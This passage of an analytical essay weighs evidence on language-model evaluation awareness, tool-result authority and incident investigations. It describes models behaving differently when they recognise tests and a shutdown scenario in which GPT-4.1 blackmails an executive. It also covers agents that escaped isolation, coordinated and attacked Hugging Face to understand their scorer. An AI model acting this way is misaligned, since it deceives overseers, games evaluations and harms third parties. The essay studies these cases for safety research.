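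|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Partial refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% |

Clear refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points, or about 150 tasks. The comparison is paired, so the fall supports the third claim for this model and this pair of framings. Compliance hardly changed and nearly all the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so the fall does not show that the model became more willing to do harm.

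A model could also respond differently to a hypothetical question without any notion of a test. Someone who asks a hypothetical question is saying that nobody will act on the answer, which is a reason to treat the request as less dangerous.

A second experiment addressed test recognition more directly. It gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, either unchanged or with one of four framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the unchanged requests. Telling them that a grader would assess the response lowered this to 13.2 per cent, as one would expect if models behave better under test. But telling them that the situation was real lowered it further, to 12.2 per cent. If the models were cautious because they recognised a test, telling them that the situation was real should not have had the same effect. Both statements may have lowered compliance by making the request seem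 more serious.

The effects varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. In Qwen2-7B, a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30.1 points. Of the 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant effect when a language model judged the responses, but only one did when they were scored by a keyword search for refusals.

As a control, Nayan and colleagues ran identical harmless prompts twice and found almost no difference. This measures noise in the procedure, but it doesn't test how an irrelevant sentence of the same length would change the response to a harmful request. Some of the effect might therefore come from adding any sentence at all.

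### Why a framing effect does not show that recognition carried it

A framing may change whether the model recognises a test, but it also changes what the request means, how serious it sounds and which words the model has just read. Any of these changes can affect the response. The fourth claim is only about the effect of recognising a test.

Let Y(f, m) be the refusal rate when the prompt has framing f and the model's internal registering of a test is in state m. The real framing, R, normally produces state m_R, and the hypothetical one, H, produces m_H. The whole effect of the framing then splits into two parts:

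Y(H, m_H) − Y(R, m_R) = [Y(H, m_H) − Y(H, m_R)] + [Y(H, m_R) − Y(R, m_R)].

The first bracket is the part of the effect due to recognition, because it keeps the hypothetical wording and changes only what the model registers. The second is the effect of the wording by every other route. The experiment on refusals measured Y(H, m_H) as 10.7 per cent and Y(R, m_R) as 16.5 per cent. It did not measure Y(H, m_R), the refusal rate when the prompt says "hypothetical" but the model registers the situation as it would under the real framing. If that rate were 16.5 per cent, recognition would account for the whole 5.8-point difference, and if it were 10.7 per cent, for none of it. If it were 14.0 per cent, recognition would account for 3.3 points and other routes for 2.5.

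Running more prompts under the two framings cannot show how much of the difference in behaviour comes from the model recognising the test and how much comes from the wording itself. An experimenter has to intervene on the model's internal state to hold recognition fixed while the wording changes, for example by patching in activations from the other run.

Even if experiments show separately that framing changes whether a model recognises a test and that recognition changes refusals, framing may not change refusals through recognition. Framing might affect recognition on only half the prompts, while recognition affects refusals only on the other half. Both effects would appear in the averages, but framing would not change refusals through recognition on any prompt.

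The models' written reasoning gives a partial check on whether they recognised a test. In the experiment on refusals, phrases suggesting such awareness appeared in 1.7 per cent of reasoning traces under the real framing and 3.9 per cent under the hypothetical one. Even if awareness of a test had prevented a refusal in every one of those 3.9 per cent, it would account for only 3.9 points of the 5.8-point difference. The rest would have to come from recognition that the model did not state, or from something else.

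A comparison across models gives some evidence against the fourth claim. If recognising a test changed behaviour, we might expect the models best at recognising tests to change most with the framing. Nayan and colleagues found that models better at sorting transcripts tended to be less susceptible to the framing of harmful requests (rank correlation −0.79). The correlation was nearly as strong after they allowed for model size, and within instruction-tuned models alone. However, better safety training might explain it by making models both better at recognising tests and steadier in their refusals. A correlation across models is also weak evidence about what happens inside any one of them.

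In one task in *Value Leakage* (2026), a note about a donation could bias a model's answer. Adding a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced this bias in almost all the models and made them mention testing more often. The paper argues that hidden awareness of a test was unlikely to have caused the original bias, because a model that already knew it was being tested would not have reacted to the sentence. This inference is reasonable if awareness is all or nothing, but a model that half suspects a test may become more certain when told. The sentence might also work as a hint to answer carefully.

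### Pushing the internal state

Steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations, comes closer to testing the fourth claim because the prompt stays the same. Nayan and colleagues took their directions from the difference between test-like and real-use prompts. Steering at a single layer had almost no effect in three models, changing the AUROC for sorting transcripts by at most 0.017.

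They then steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards "test" at three layers at once, with a random direction as the control.

| Measure | Change with the learned direction | Change with the random direction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for telling tests from real use | −0.123 | +0.009 |
| Harmful requests that succeeded | +7.5 points | −2.5 points |

The learned direction clearly had an effect that the random one did not. On a third task, about whether the model was under a developer's oversight, a score rose from −0.05 to 0.945. Nayan and colleagues attribute the rise to the model calling every real-use prompt a test. That would normally lower a measure of how well a model separates tests from real use, so it is hard to tell what this score represents.

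When the steering was reversed, the random direction had nearly as much effect as the learned one. Without steering, Llama classified 78.7 per cent of test transcripts and 67.1 per cent of real ones as tests, a gap of about 11.5 points. Reversed steering narrowed the gap by 6.0 points with the learned direction and by 5.3 with the random one. Nearly all of the effect could therefore come from disturbing the activations, so the claim that random controls reproduce none of the effects is too strong.

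Steering Llama towards "test" also lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 84.8 to 81.8 per cent. A small part of its trouble in sorting transcripts may therefore come from a general loss of ability.

The effect on harmful requests is the most relevant and the most puzzling. Pushing Llama towards "test" made it less safe, by 15 requests out of 200, and pushing it towards "real use" made it safer by the same amount. People worried about evaluation awareness would expect the opposite. The written framing also had the opposite effect, since mentioning a grader made the 35 models comply less on average. If the framing worked through the steered direction, pushing Llama towards "test" should have made it comply less too. The comparison isn't exact, because one result is for a single model and the other is an average, but it doesn't support the idea that the framing works through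 this direction.

The experiment shows that changing activations along this direction, at three layers and at this strength, affects how one model sorts transcripts and answers harmful requests. Changing a single layer had a negligible effect, but the models may still use the information there, since other layers may hold copies of it.

### Prompts that separate format from context

Standard tests often have numbered options, fixed answer formats and tidy wording, which real conversations rarely have. In most collections of transcripts, a model that knows nothing about tests could therefore do well at telling the two apart by their format.

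Nayan and colleagues checked this on new items, 5,733 prompts from a dataset by Devbunova that crosses format with context. It includes real-use requests written like benchmark questions and test questions written casually. A model that calls everything in benchmark format a test would do this:

| | Test context | Real-use context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | "Test", right | "Test", wrong |
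| Casual format | "Real use", wrong | "Real use", right |

With equal numbers of prompts in each cell, it would be right half the time, however well it did on prompts where format and context match.

Several of the models that had sorted the chat transcripts best fell to roughly chance level. Gemma2-9B-Instruct went from an AUROC of 0.676 to 0.508, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.644 to 0.491. Both correctly classified more than 90 per cent of the test prompts in benchmark format but almost none of the real-use prompts in the same format. They had sorted the chat transcripts better than chance, but that result did not support a general claim that they recognise tests.

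The best score out of 32 runs was 0.622, from Gemma3-1B-Instruct. This is weak evidence that this small model is unusually good at recognising tests, because models of its size had been near chance on the chat transcripts and the highest of 32 scores will overstate ability. Phi-4-mini-instruct scored 0.329, so far below chance (0.5) that its answers must have depended on some cue that was misleading in these prompts.

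Probes did somewhat better than the models' own answers. For Gemma2-9B-Instruct, the probe on the best layer reached 0.718 on the crossed prompts, so the model's activations may hold information about context that its answers don't reflect. But that layer was the best of about 40, and the average over layers was 0.537.

The models in this study had at most 32 billion parameters, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) argues that larger models depend less on format. We can't assume that the failure on crossed prompts extends to the largest models without testing them.

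Nayan and colleagues conclude from all their experiments that evaluation awareness consists of several weakly related abilities, because only one of 15 correlations between their measures was significant. With about 34 models, however, a study will miss a true correlation below about 0.34 more often than not. Several of the models also share a family or even the same weights, so the effective number is smaller. The data rule out a single ability that dominates all the measures, but moderate correlations between the measures remain possible.

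### Recognition that a model does not state

A developer can look for signs in a model's writing that it recognises a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared this method with probes in six open models. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described the user as a real person or an evaluator. At the best layer, every probe separated an honesty benchmark from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7, while random directions stayed near 0.5. An arbitrary direction is therefore not enough to separate the two collections, but differences in topic or style between them could still explain the probes' results.

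The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge model gave at least 93.9 per cent of each model's responses a score of 0 on a scale from 0 to 3. The probe also did not predict which prompts would lead to a mention. The rank correlation between probe scores and mentions stayed below 0.19, about the same as for random directions.

That figure is less damning than it looks, because a correlation with a rare event cannot be large. If a share q of the responses mention a test, and the probe ranks all of them above the rest, the rank correlation is

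√(3q(1 − q)).

For Qwen3-32B, q is about 0.053, so even a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.39. The actual probe reached 0.188. For Nemotron3-49B, q is 0.0017 and the maximum correlation is 0.07. Because these maximums are so low, comparing the probe with random directions is more informative than looking at the size of the correlation. The probe did slightly better than random directions in two models and no better in the other four.

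The number of mentions counted also depends on how the judge is prompted. With a looser prompt, the judge found awareness in 57 to 67 per cent of responses from fully trained Olmo models, compared with 3 to 6 per cent with the first prompt. Heidari and colleagues read 80 of the responses on which the two versions disagreed most and found explicit talk of evaluation in only four. The looser version had mostly counted ordinary reasoning about instructions.

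Steering four models towards "test" raised the average score for stated awareness by about 0.2 to 1.5 points at the most responsive settings. This shows that the steering direction can affect what the models say about testing. The experiment did not measure refusals or other safety behaviour under steering, so it doesn't show whether recognising a test changes safety behaviour. A direction built from prompts that mention evaluators might simply make words about evaluation more likely.

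### A model trained to leave a mark

The researchers in all these studies want to detect whether the model registered a given prompt as a test, but they have no label for that. They know only whether the prompt came from a benchmark. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to create this label by training Qwen3.5-27B to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt to be a test. They first trained it on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that do this, and then trained it not to discuss testing in its reasoning.

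The table shows how often the symbol appeared, in per cent of responses.

| Prompts | No statement | Told it is a test | Told it is not a test | Steered towards test | Steered towards real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 90.6 |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0 | 94.3 | 0.0 | 40.8 | 0.2 |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 37.5 | 0.9 |

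When a prompt includes an explicit statement about whether it is a test, the symbol closely matches that statement, so it does not depend only on the form of the question. Without such a statement, the symbol depends on exam-like features. It appeared on nearly every exam question but on only one in twenty harmful requests, even though safety researchers wrote both as tests, so whether this model "recognises tests" depends on the kind of test. The training also did not extend to tasks in which the model uses tools. In one tool-use benchmark, the symbol appeared in only 6.3 per cent of responses even when the prompt included a statement that it was a test.

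Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol to check three methods of detecting recognition from activations before the answer. They built the methods on the original model, which had never learned what the symbol meant. At the best place to read activations, the best of many variants of each method had a moderate median AUROC across four sets of prompts: 0.661 for probes, 0.717 for a method that translates activations into likely words, and 0.632 for a second model trained to describe activations. In one set, the first word of the prompt was a giveaway, predicting the symbol with an AUROC of 0.973.

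This is a reason to be careful with the probe score of 0.99 in Gemma, where the label was the source of the prompt. Probes do much worse when the label is what the model did with a particular prompt, although the two studies used different models and probes.

One of the probes used the same 16 pairs as Heidari and colleagues. Its median AUROC for predicting the symbol was 0.485, no better than guessing. But steering along the probe's direction raised the rate of the symbol on harmful requests from 5.0 to 40.8 per cent. A direction can therefore control a response without predicting when it will occur on ordinary prompts.

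The model learned to use the symbol in training, so the symbol may behave differently from natural recognition. Using it also isn't a safety behaviour. The experiment shows that statements about testing change whether this model marks a prompt as a test, but it doesn't show whether marking a prompt this way changes the model's other behaviour.

### Direct tests of the fourth claim, and frontier models

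Researchers deliberately created the clearest case of test recognition changing a model's behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues report that Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type hints to its Python code in evaluations but not in real use. Steering the model towards "real use" made it add them less often. This shows that a model's behaviour *can* depend on recognising a test, and that an intervention can reveal the dependence. It does not show how often ordinary training produces this dependence.

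Studies of models without such training have produced different results. Donnelly and colleagues cite two of them. In work by Schoen and colleagues, adding or removing reasoning about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions. In work by Knecht and colleagues, similar edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. Both findings could be right, because the studies measured different behaviour in different models. Editing written reasoning also tests only the effect of recognition that the model has written down.

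How often a model mentions evaluation unprompted is a poor guide to how often it recognises one. The UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after an interaction, whether it had been an evaluation. According to figures that Donnelly and colleagues take from Anthropic's system card, the share of evaluations identified rose from 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 45.5 per cent for Opus 4.6, while the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent.

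Anthropic has also intervened inside its models. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes the company's finding that inhibiting the model's representations of evaluation led to modest increases in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour. No other evidence on frontier models comes as close to the fourth claim, because the scenario stays the same while the internal state changes. Attributing the increase to recognition would require knowing how much an equally large edit in an unrelated direction raises the same behaviour. Llama's response to a random direction shows that the effect of such an edit can be large.

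In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned evaluation much more than earlier models did, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had so far seen "only modest behavioral effects". Heidari and colleagues, however, cite a third-party evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned evaluation too often for the results to be reliable. The evaluator could decline without showing that recognition had changed the model's behaviour, because nobody could rule that out.

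OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) takes a similar position. Its 9 September revision says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test can produce the same clean record as one that would behave well anyway, and more tests that the model recognises would not distinguish the two.

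## Which test fits which claim, and can stages be skipped or reordered?

The tests an observer can run depend on their access to the system. Someone with only the logs can read what the system received and produced. Someone who can rerun the system can also change an input and compare the responses. Someone who can open it can read and edit its internal state. The table lists the minimum access each test needs.

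| Test | Access needed | Claim it can support | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the record of what reached the system | Logs | The input arrived, or it never did. | It arrived, so it mattered. |
| Compare logged cases with and without the input | Logs | The input and the response tend to occur together. | The input caused the response. |
| Read the system's stated reasons | Logs | The system gave these reasons. | These reasons produced the response. |
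| Ask a question that only the input answers | Rerunning | The system can draw on the input. | It drew on the input in its original answer. |
| Remove the input | Rerunning | The response depends on the input's presence. | No change means that the system ignored the input. |
| Substitute other content of the same kind and length | Rerunning | The response depends on what the input says. | The original content was helping. |
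| Set two sources against each other | Rerunning | One source prevails when they disagree. | The same source is at work when they agree. |
| Train a probe, with control labels | Opening | This kind of probe can read the information. | The system uses the information. |
| Edit the internal state, with a matched edit as control | Opening | The response changes under this edit. | The system normally works this way. |
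| Repeat a frozen test on new items | As for the original test | The result holds for items made in the same way. | The explanation of the result is correct. |

Logs are most decisive when they rule out an input, but they can also support a claim that the system uses an input if someone has already set that input at random. Suppose a company randomly chooses half its users and gives their chatbots an extra instruction. An outsider who later obtains the logs can compare the two halves as if they had run the experiment themselves, because Woodward's conditions concern how the input was set, not who set it.

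An observer who can rerun the system can test both use and generality without examining its internals. Examining them can show where the information travels, but doesn't strengthen the claim of use. In Eftekharizadeh's experiments, rewriting the expert's cue clearly changed the models' explanations, but editing the models' internals revealed no route specific to the cue.

### Which stages can an observer skip?

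Since use implies availability, an observer can begin with the intervention and test availability separately only if the response stays the same.

This shortcut depends on a clean intervention, one that changes only the thing being tested, because the result shows only that *something* that differed between the two versions was available. Lorup's first likelihood test swapped in private reasoning of a different length, so a change in the result might have shown only that the model is sensitive to the position of each word.

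An observer can also test use and generality together by fixing the design in advance and measuring the average effect on a large sample of items. The observer needs a separate replication if they developed the prompt or first noticed the effect on the same items.

Replication is sometimes unnecessary. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) describes a program that stores an accurate map of six places and searches it for routes. The program finds every place one step from the start, then every place two steps away, and so on. The first route it finds to any place must therefore be one of the shortest. This argument covers every pair of places on the map, including pairs that nobody has tested, provided the map is accurate and the program runs as described. Researchers rarely know a language model's workings this well, so they usually need to test their claims on new items.

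Replication cannot fix an intervention that changed several things at once. Suppose an intervention changes three features of a prompt, and their effects a, b and c add up. The experiment estimates only the sum, a + b + c. With enough items, the researcher may learn that the sum is very close to 30 percentage points, but however many items are tested, the whole effect could still come from any one of the features or from a mixture.

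### Three studies of tool results

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked whether a model is more likely to accept a claim that arrives as a *tool result*, the formatted reply a model receives when it calls a program. The question arose from studying the memory of AI agents. An agent may save an unchecked guess, and a later session may retrieve it as a tool result, which makes it look like a fact that someone has looked up.

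In each trial, Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item, or abstain. The table shows how often it gave a wrong code that Bronder had planted, leaving out two trials he could not score.

| Study | Source of the wrong code | Model gave the wrong code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 August) | None | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 22 |
| 1 | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
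| 1 | A tool result marked "unchecked", with other added fields | 15 of 24 |
| 2 (13 August) | An earlier statement by the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 (14 August) | A tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | A record in the text of the user's message | 60 of 60 |

Study 2 was a preregistered repeat of the main comparison. The model gave the wrong code seven times in 48 trials, always after a tool result. If the source made no difference, the probability that all seven would fall among the 24 tool-result trials is

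C(24, 7) / C(48, 7) = 346,104 / 73,629,072 = 0.0047,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Chance is therefore a poor explanation.

The tool result differed from the assistant's statement in its role, format, position and link to a tool call. The user had also told the model to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result fulfilled that request. Study 2 kept all these differences, so it could not show which of them mattered.

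In Study 3, the user announced two records in advance. Both arrived in the final message, one as a tool result and the other as ordinary text, and Bronder varied which one gave a code for the item. When the ordinary text gave the code, the model answered with the wrong code every time, so it could adopt a claim that didn't arrive as a tool result.

Study 3 leaves open whether tool results have a special effect. Ordinary text had already reached 100 per cent, so the tool result could not do better, and the new instructions make the rates hard to compare with the earlier ones. Anthropic's interface also requires a tool result to follow a tool call and to come before any ordinary text in the same message, so nobody can separate those features through that interface. A researcher with an open model could write the raw prompt in another order.

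Bronder stopped after Study 3. He argues that another identical repeat would mainly make the estimated rate more precise, and that a second task or another company's model would broaden the evidence without clarifying the cause. He is right if the claim is that tool results carry special authority. But a developer whose agents always receive memories in this form needs to know the form's overall effect, and testing new tasks and models would help with that.

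Bronder could have continued instead of stopping. An internal review had recommended a third condition in Study 3, to help distinguish deference to tool results from a willingness to use any record the task supplies, but he did not run it. The fall from 14 to 7 adoptions in four days, under the same model name, is also still unexplained. Two tests of that fall, which he chose after seeing the data, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.021.

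The warning label has the same problem on a smaller scale. When the record held the correct code, the model gave it in 11 of 12 trials with the plain tool result, but in only 3 of 12 with the version marked "unchecked". That version also added ten fields and rearranged the record, so the word "unchecked" may not have caused the drop.

### A tendency and an incident

Bronder's rates describe a tendency, but after something goes wrong, people often want to know why the system did it on that occasion. This is a counterfactual question about a single run. An investigator can propose a cause, rerun the system with and without that cause, and compare how often the behaviour recurs.

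*Sample binary causal claims*, a set of explanations checked in this way, covers a programming mistake. A user pasted database code with a field called `relatedReviews` and asked how to find a film's reviews. The model wrote `related_reviews`, which does not exist in the code and would cause an error. It made this mistake in 22 of 30 reruns of the same prompt.

When the experimenters renamed the field `xyzFooBar`, the model wrote `related_reviews` in none of 30 runs. That count is weak evidence about the cause, because a model would be unlikely to write `related_reviews` for a field with a completely different name. The model also copied `xyzFooBar` exactly and never turned it into something like `xyz_foo_bar`, which is more informative. In a cleaner test, the experimenters kept the name `relatedReviews` but changed the field's type. The model then copied the name correctly about 100 per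 cent of the time, so the field's type mattered.

Such rates also limit what an investigator can say about the answer the user actually received. Let p(1) be the rate of the mistake with the suspected cause present, and p(0) the rate without it. If the cause raises the rate, the share of mistaken runs in which it made the difference lies between

[p(1) − p(0)] / p(1) and [1 − p(0)] / p(1),

with the upper limit capped at 1. The range of 43 to 86 per cent in the chemistry example came from the same reasoning.

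For the field's type, p(1) is 0.73 and p(0) is about zero, so both limits are 100 per cent and the type made the difference in essentially every mistaken run. If p(0) came from 30 runs without a mistake, the true rate could still be about 10 per cent, which would lower the first limit to about 86 per cent. Removing two settings that contained the word "reviews" only reduced the rate of mistakes to 47 per cent. That gives limits of 36 and 73 per cent, so we can't tell whether those settings made the difference in the user's case. These limits hold only if the reruns reproduce the original conditions.

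Small samples also make it hard to rule out a cause. When the experimenters changed the style of the other field names, the mistake still occurred in 57 per cent of runs, and they counted that cause as refuted. But with 30 runs in each condition, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction extends from about −7 to 40 percentage points, so the other names could have contributed.

Prism, a 2026 tool for research on evaluations, uses several AI agents to automate this cycle. One agent states competing explanations, another suggests a small change to the prompt that would help distinguish between them, and a third runs the versions. A fourth compares the transcripts without knowing the hypothesis or which version produced each transcript.

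One investigation used a well-known test in which a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. GPT-4.1 attempts blackmail in about 70 per cent of runs. Prism's agents proposed that a sentence in the prompt describing independent work as a strength caused this. Removing that sentence did not reduce blackmail, nor did removing a larger group of similar instructions.

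A third round compared the original prompt with a version without the encouragement and a version with a neutral sentence in its place, using 40 runs of each. It gave weak evidence that the wording affected how directly the model applied pressure. It also exposed a fault in the test's scorer, which flagged all 72 responses that pressured the executive directly but none of the 39 that worked only through a third party. A change that made GPT-4.1 less direct could therefore have appeared to make it less likely to use blackmail.

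An investigator also has to check that the intervention took place. If a program searches for a sentence to delete and finds no exact match, it may leave the prompt unchanged without reporting an error. The experiment then compares two identical prompts, so the sentence appears to have no effect even if it caused the behaviour.

### The agents' motive in the Hugging Face breach

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a much larger incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, but they could not rerun the main model involved. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether agents can break into software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

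Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that marked the agents' work. The rival explanation was that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and could often establish what information had reached an agent before it acted, which is good evidence of availability.

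The evidence about motive comes partly from what the agents wrote and partly from their circumstances. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret string that proves success on any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. Many were already confident that their task was impossible. They therefore had little use for stolen answers but good reason to learn how the scorer worked. Wanting to understand the scorer explains their behaviour better than wanting the answers does, but in Pearl's terms this is evidence from association.

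The private reasoning deserves more weight than an explanation given afterwards, because the agents wrote it as they worked and openly discussed cheating in it. It may still leave out things that influenced them, as models' reports often do. Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading, which is an awkward bias in a study of motives. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, since at least 96 contained faked tool calls, although the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

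A group's motive may differ from its members' motives. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work traceable to a single coordinating agent. Some agents may have joined mainly because another agent asked them to.

An intervention could test the two explanations. In a sealed copy of the setting, researchers could tell some agents that the target site held solutions but no information about the scorer, and tell others that it held information about the scorer but no solutions. If agents attack to learn about the scorer, the second group should attack more often. But about 95 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on an internal model that OpenAI has since deactivated, so the experiment would have to use a substitute, and would show only how that substitute tends to behave in a reconstructed setting. The 700 attackers in the original incident also influenced one another, so they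 provide much less evidence about how general the behaviour is than 700 independent cases would.

The logs could support a stronger test of another claim in the report, that impossible tasks drive agents to look for ways to cheat. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. The agents didn't choose their tasks, so comparing agents given possible tasks with agents given impossible ones would come close to an intervention, although the tasks may differ in other ways. But OpenAI selected the transcripts mainly by searching for use of the message board. A fair comparison would also need transcripts from the many agents that never found it.

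The agreed scope did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's proposal for such investigations includes this question, and The Decoder reports METR's view that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The available evidence supports the word "seemed", but we would need the missing intervention to claim that the agents would have left Hugging Face alone if they had already understood the scorer.

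### Does one ladder fit every claim?

Other researchers have also tried to match the wording of claims to the evidence. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, proposes seven levels:

| Level | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| L0 | A plausible hypothesis |
| L1 | A model or simulation |
| L2 | A controlled experiment in one system |
| L3 | Independent replication |
| L4 | Interventions that test the causal mechanism |
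| L5 | Replication across several contexts |
| L6 | Evidence of safety and effectiveness in practical use |

Li puts independent replication before evidence of a causal mechanism, but studies do not always follow that order. Pfungst controlled the head movements that Hans responded to, which is strong causal evidence, but he had only one horse. Bronder reproduced a difference without finding its cause, but he did the replication himself, which would not meet Li's standard of independence.

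The objection to any single ladder is that causal strength and breadth are separate dimensions. Suppose we score each from 0 to 3, and one study scores 3 for causal strength and 1 for breadth, while another scores 1 and 3. Only the first study sufficiently supports a claim that requires at least 2 for causal strength and 1 for breadth, and only the second sufficiently supports a claim that requires at least 1 and 2. Adding the scores gives both studies 4, which hides this difference, and ranking either study higher would be wrong for one of the claims.

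Li largely accepts this point. In the formal version of the scheme, evidence supports a claim only if it covers all of the claim's requirements. That version has seven items, and it lists causal identification and external validity separately. Li presents the ladder as a reporting template that each field has to adapt.

Breadth has several dimensions too. Wu compares two programs that hold the same map and answer every question about it identically, but only one can build a new map from reports about another place. Asking more questions about the old map cannot reveal this difference. Wu therefore lists five kinds of achievement, says that they are not successive grades, and gives for each a further claim that it does not establish. For instance, success at applying a rule doesn't show that a system could discover the rule from examples.

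*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Brain Researcher, a platform for analysing brain scans. Before any analysis runs, the researcher can record the question, the permitted analyses and the criteria for success or failure. A review then gives each claim one of six verdicts: accepted, qualified, revised, blocked, rejected or deferred.

The verdict can preserve information that a level would lose. One claim was that schizophrenia affects connections between certain brain networks more than connections within them. It held in all 12 versions of the analysis that used either of two connectivity measures, and in none of the 12 that used the other two. Chen and colleagues recorded the claim as "qualified" and noted that it depended on the measure. The automated review had earlier missed a serious error, in which the software counted significant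 differences in the wrong direction as support. A human reviewer found it by inspecting the code and results.

The objection is therefore sound if people use a ladder as a score. A fixed order can still help in planning work on a claim that needs both causal evidence and breadth. Testing an intervention on a few items before a large replication can reveal that it changes several things at once. But when the effect is in doubt, replication should come first. With ten claims, Kwon found an apparent difference between Haiku and Sonnet that disappeared with sixty. A researcher who had studied the models' internals to explain that difference would have been explaining noise.

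A sentence that states both dimensions is often clearer than a level. For Bronder's first two studies, it might read: "In two runs of one artificial task, Claude Opus 5 adopted a false code more often from this tool-result package than from an earlier assistant statement, but it is not known which part of the package caused the difference."
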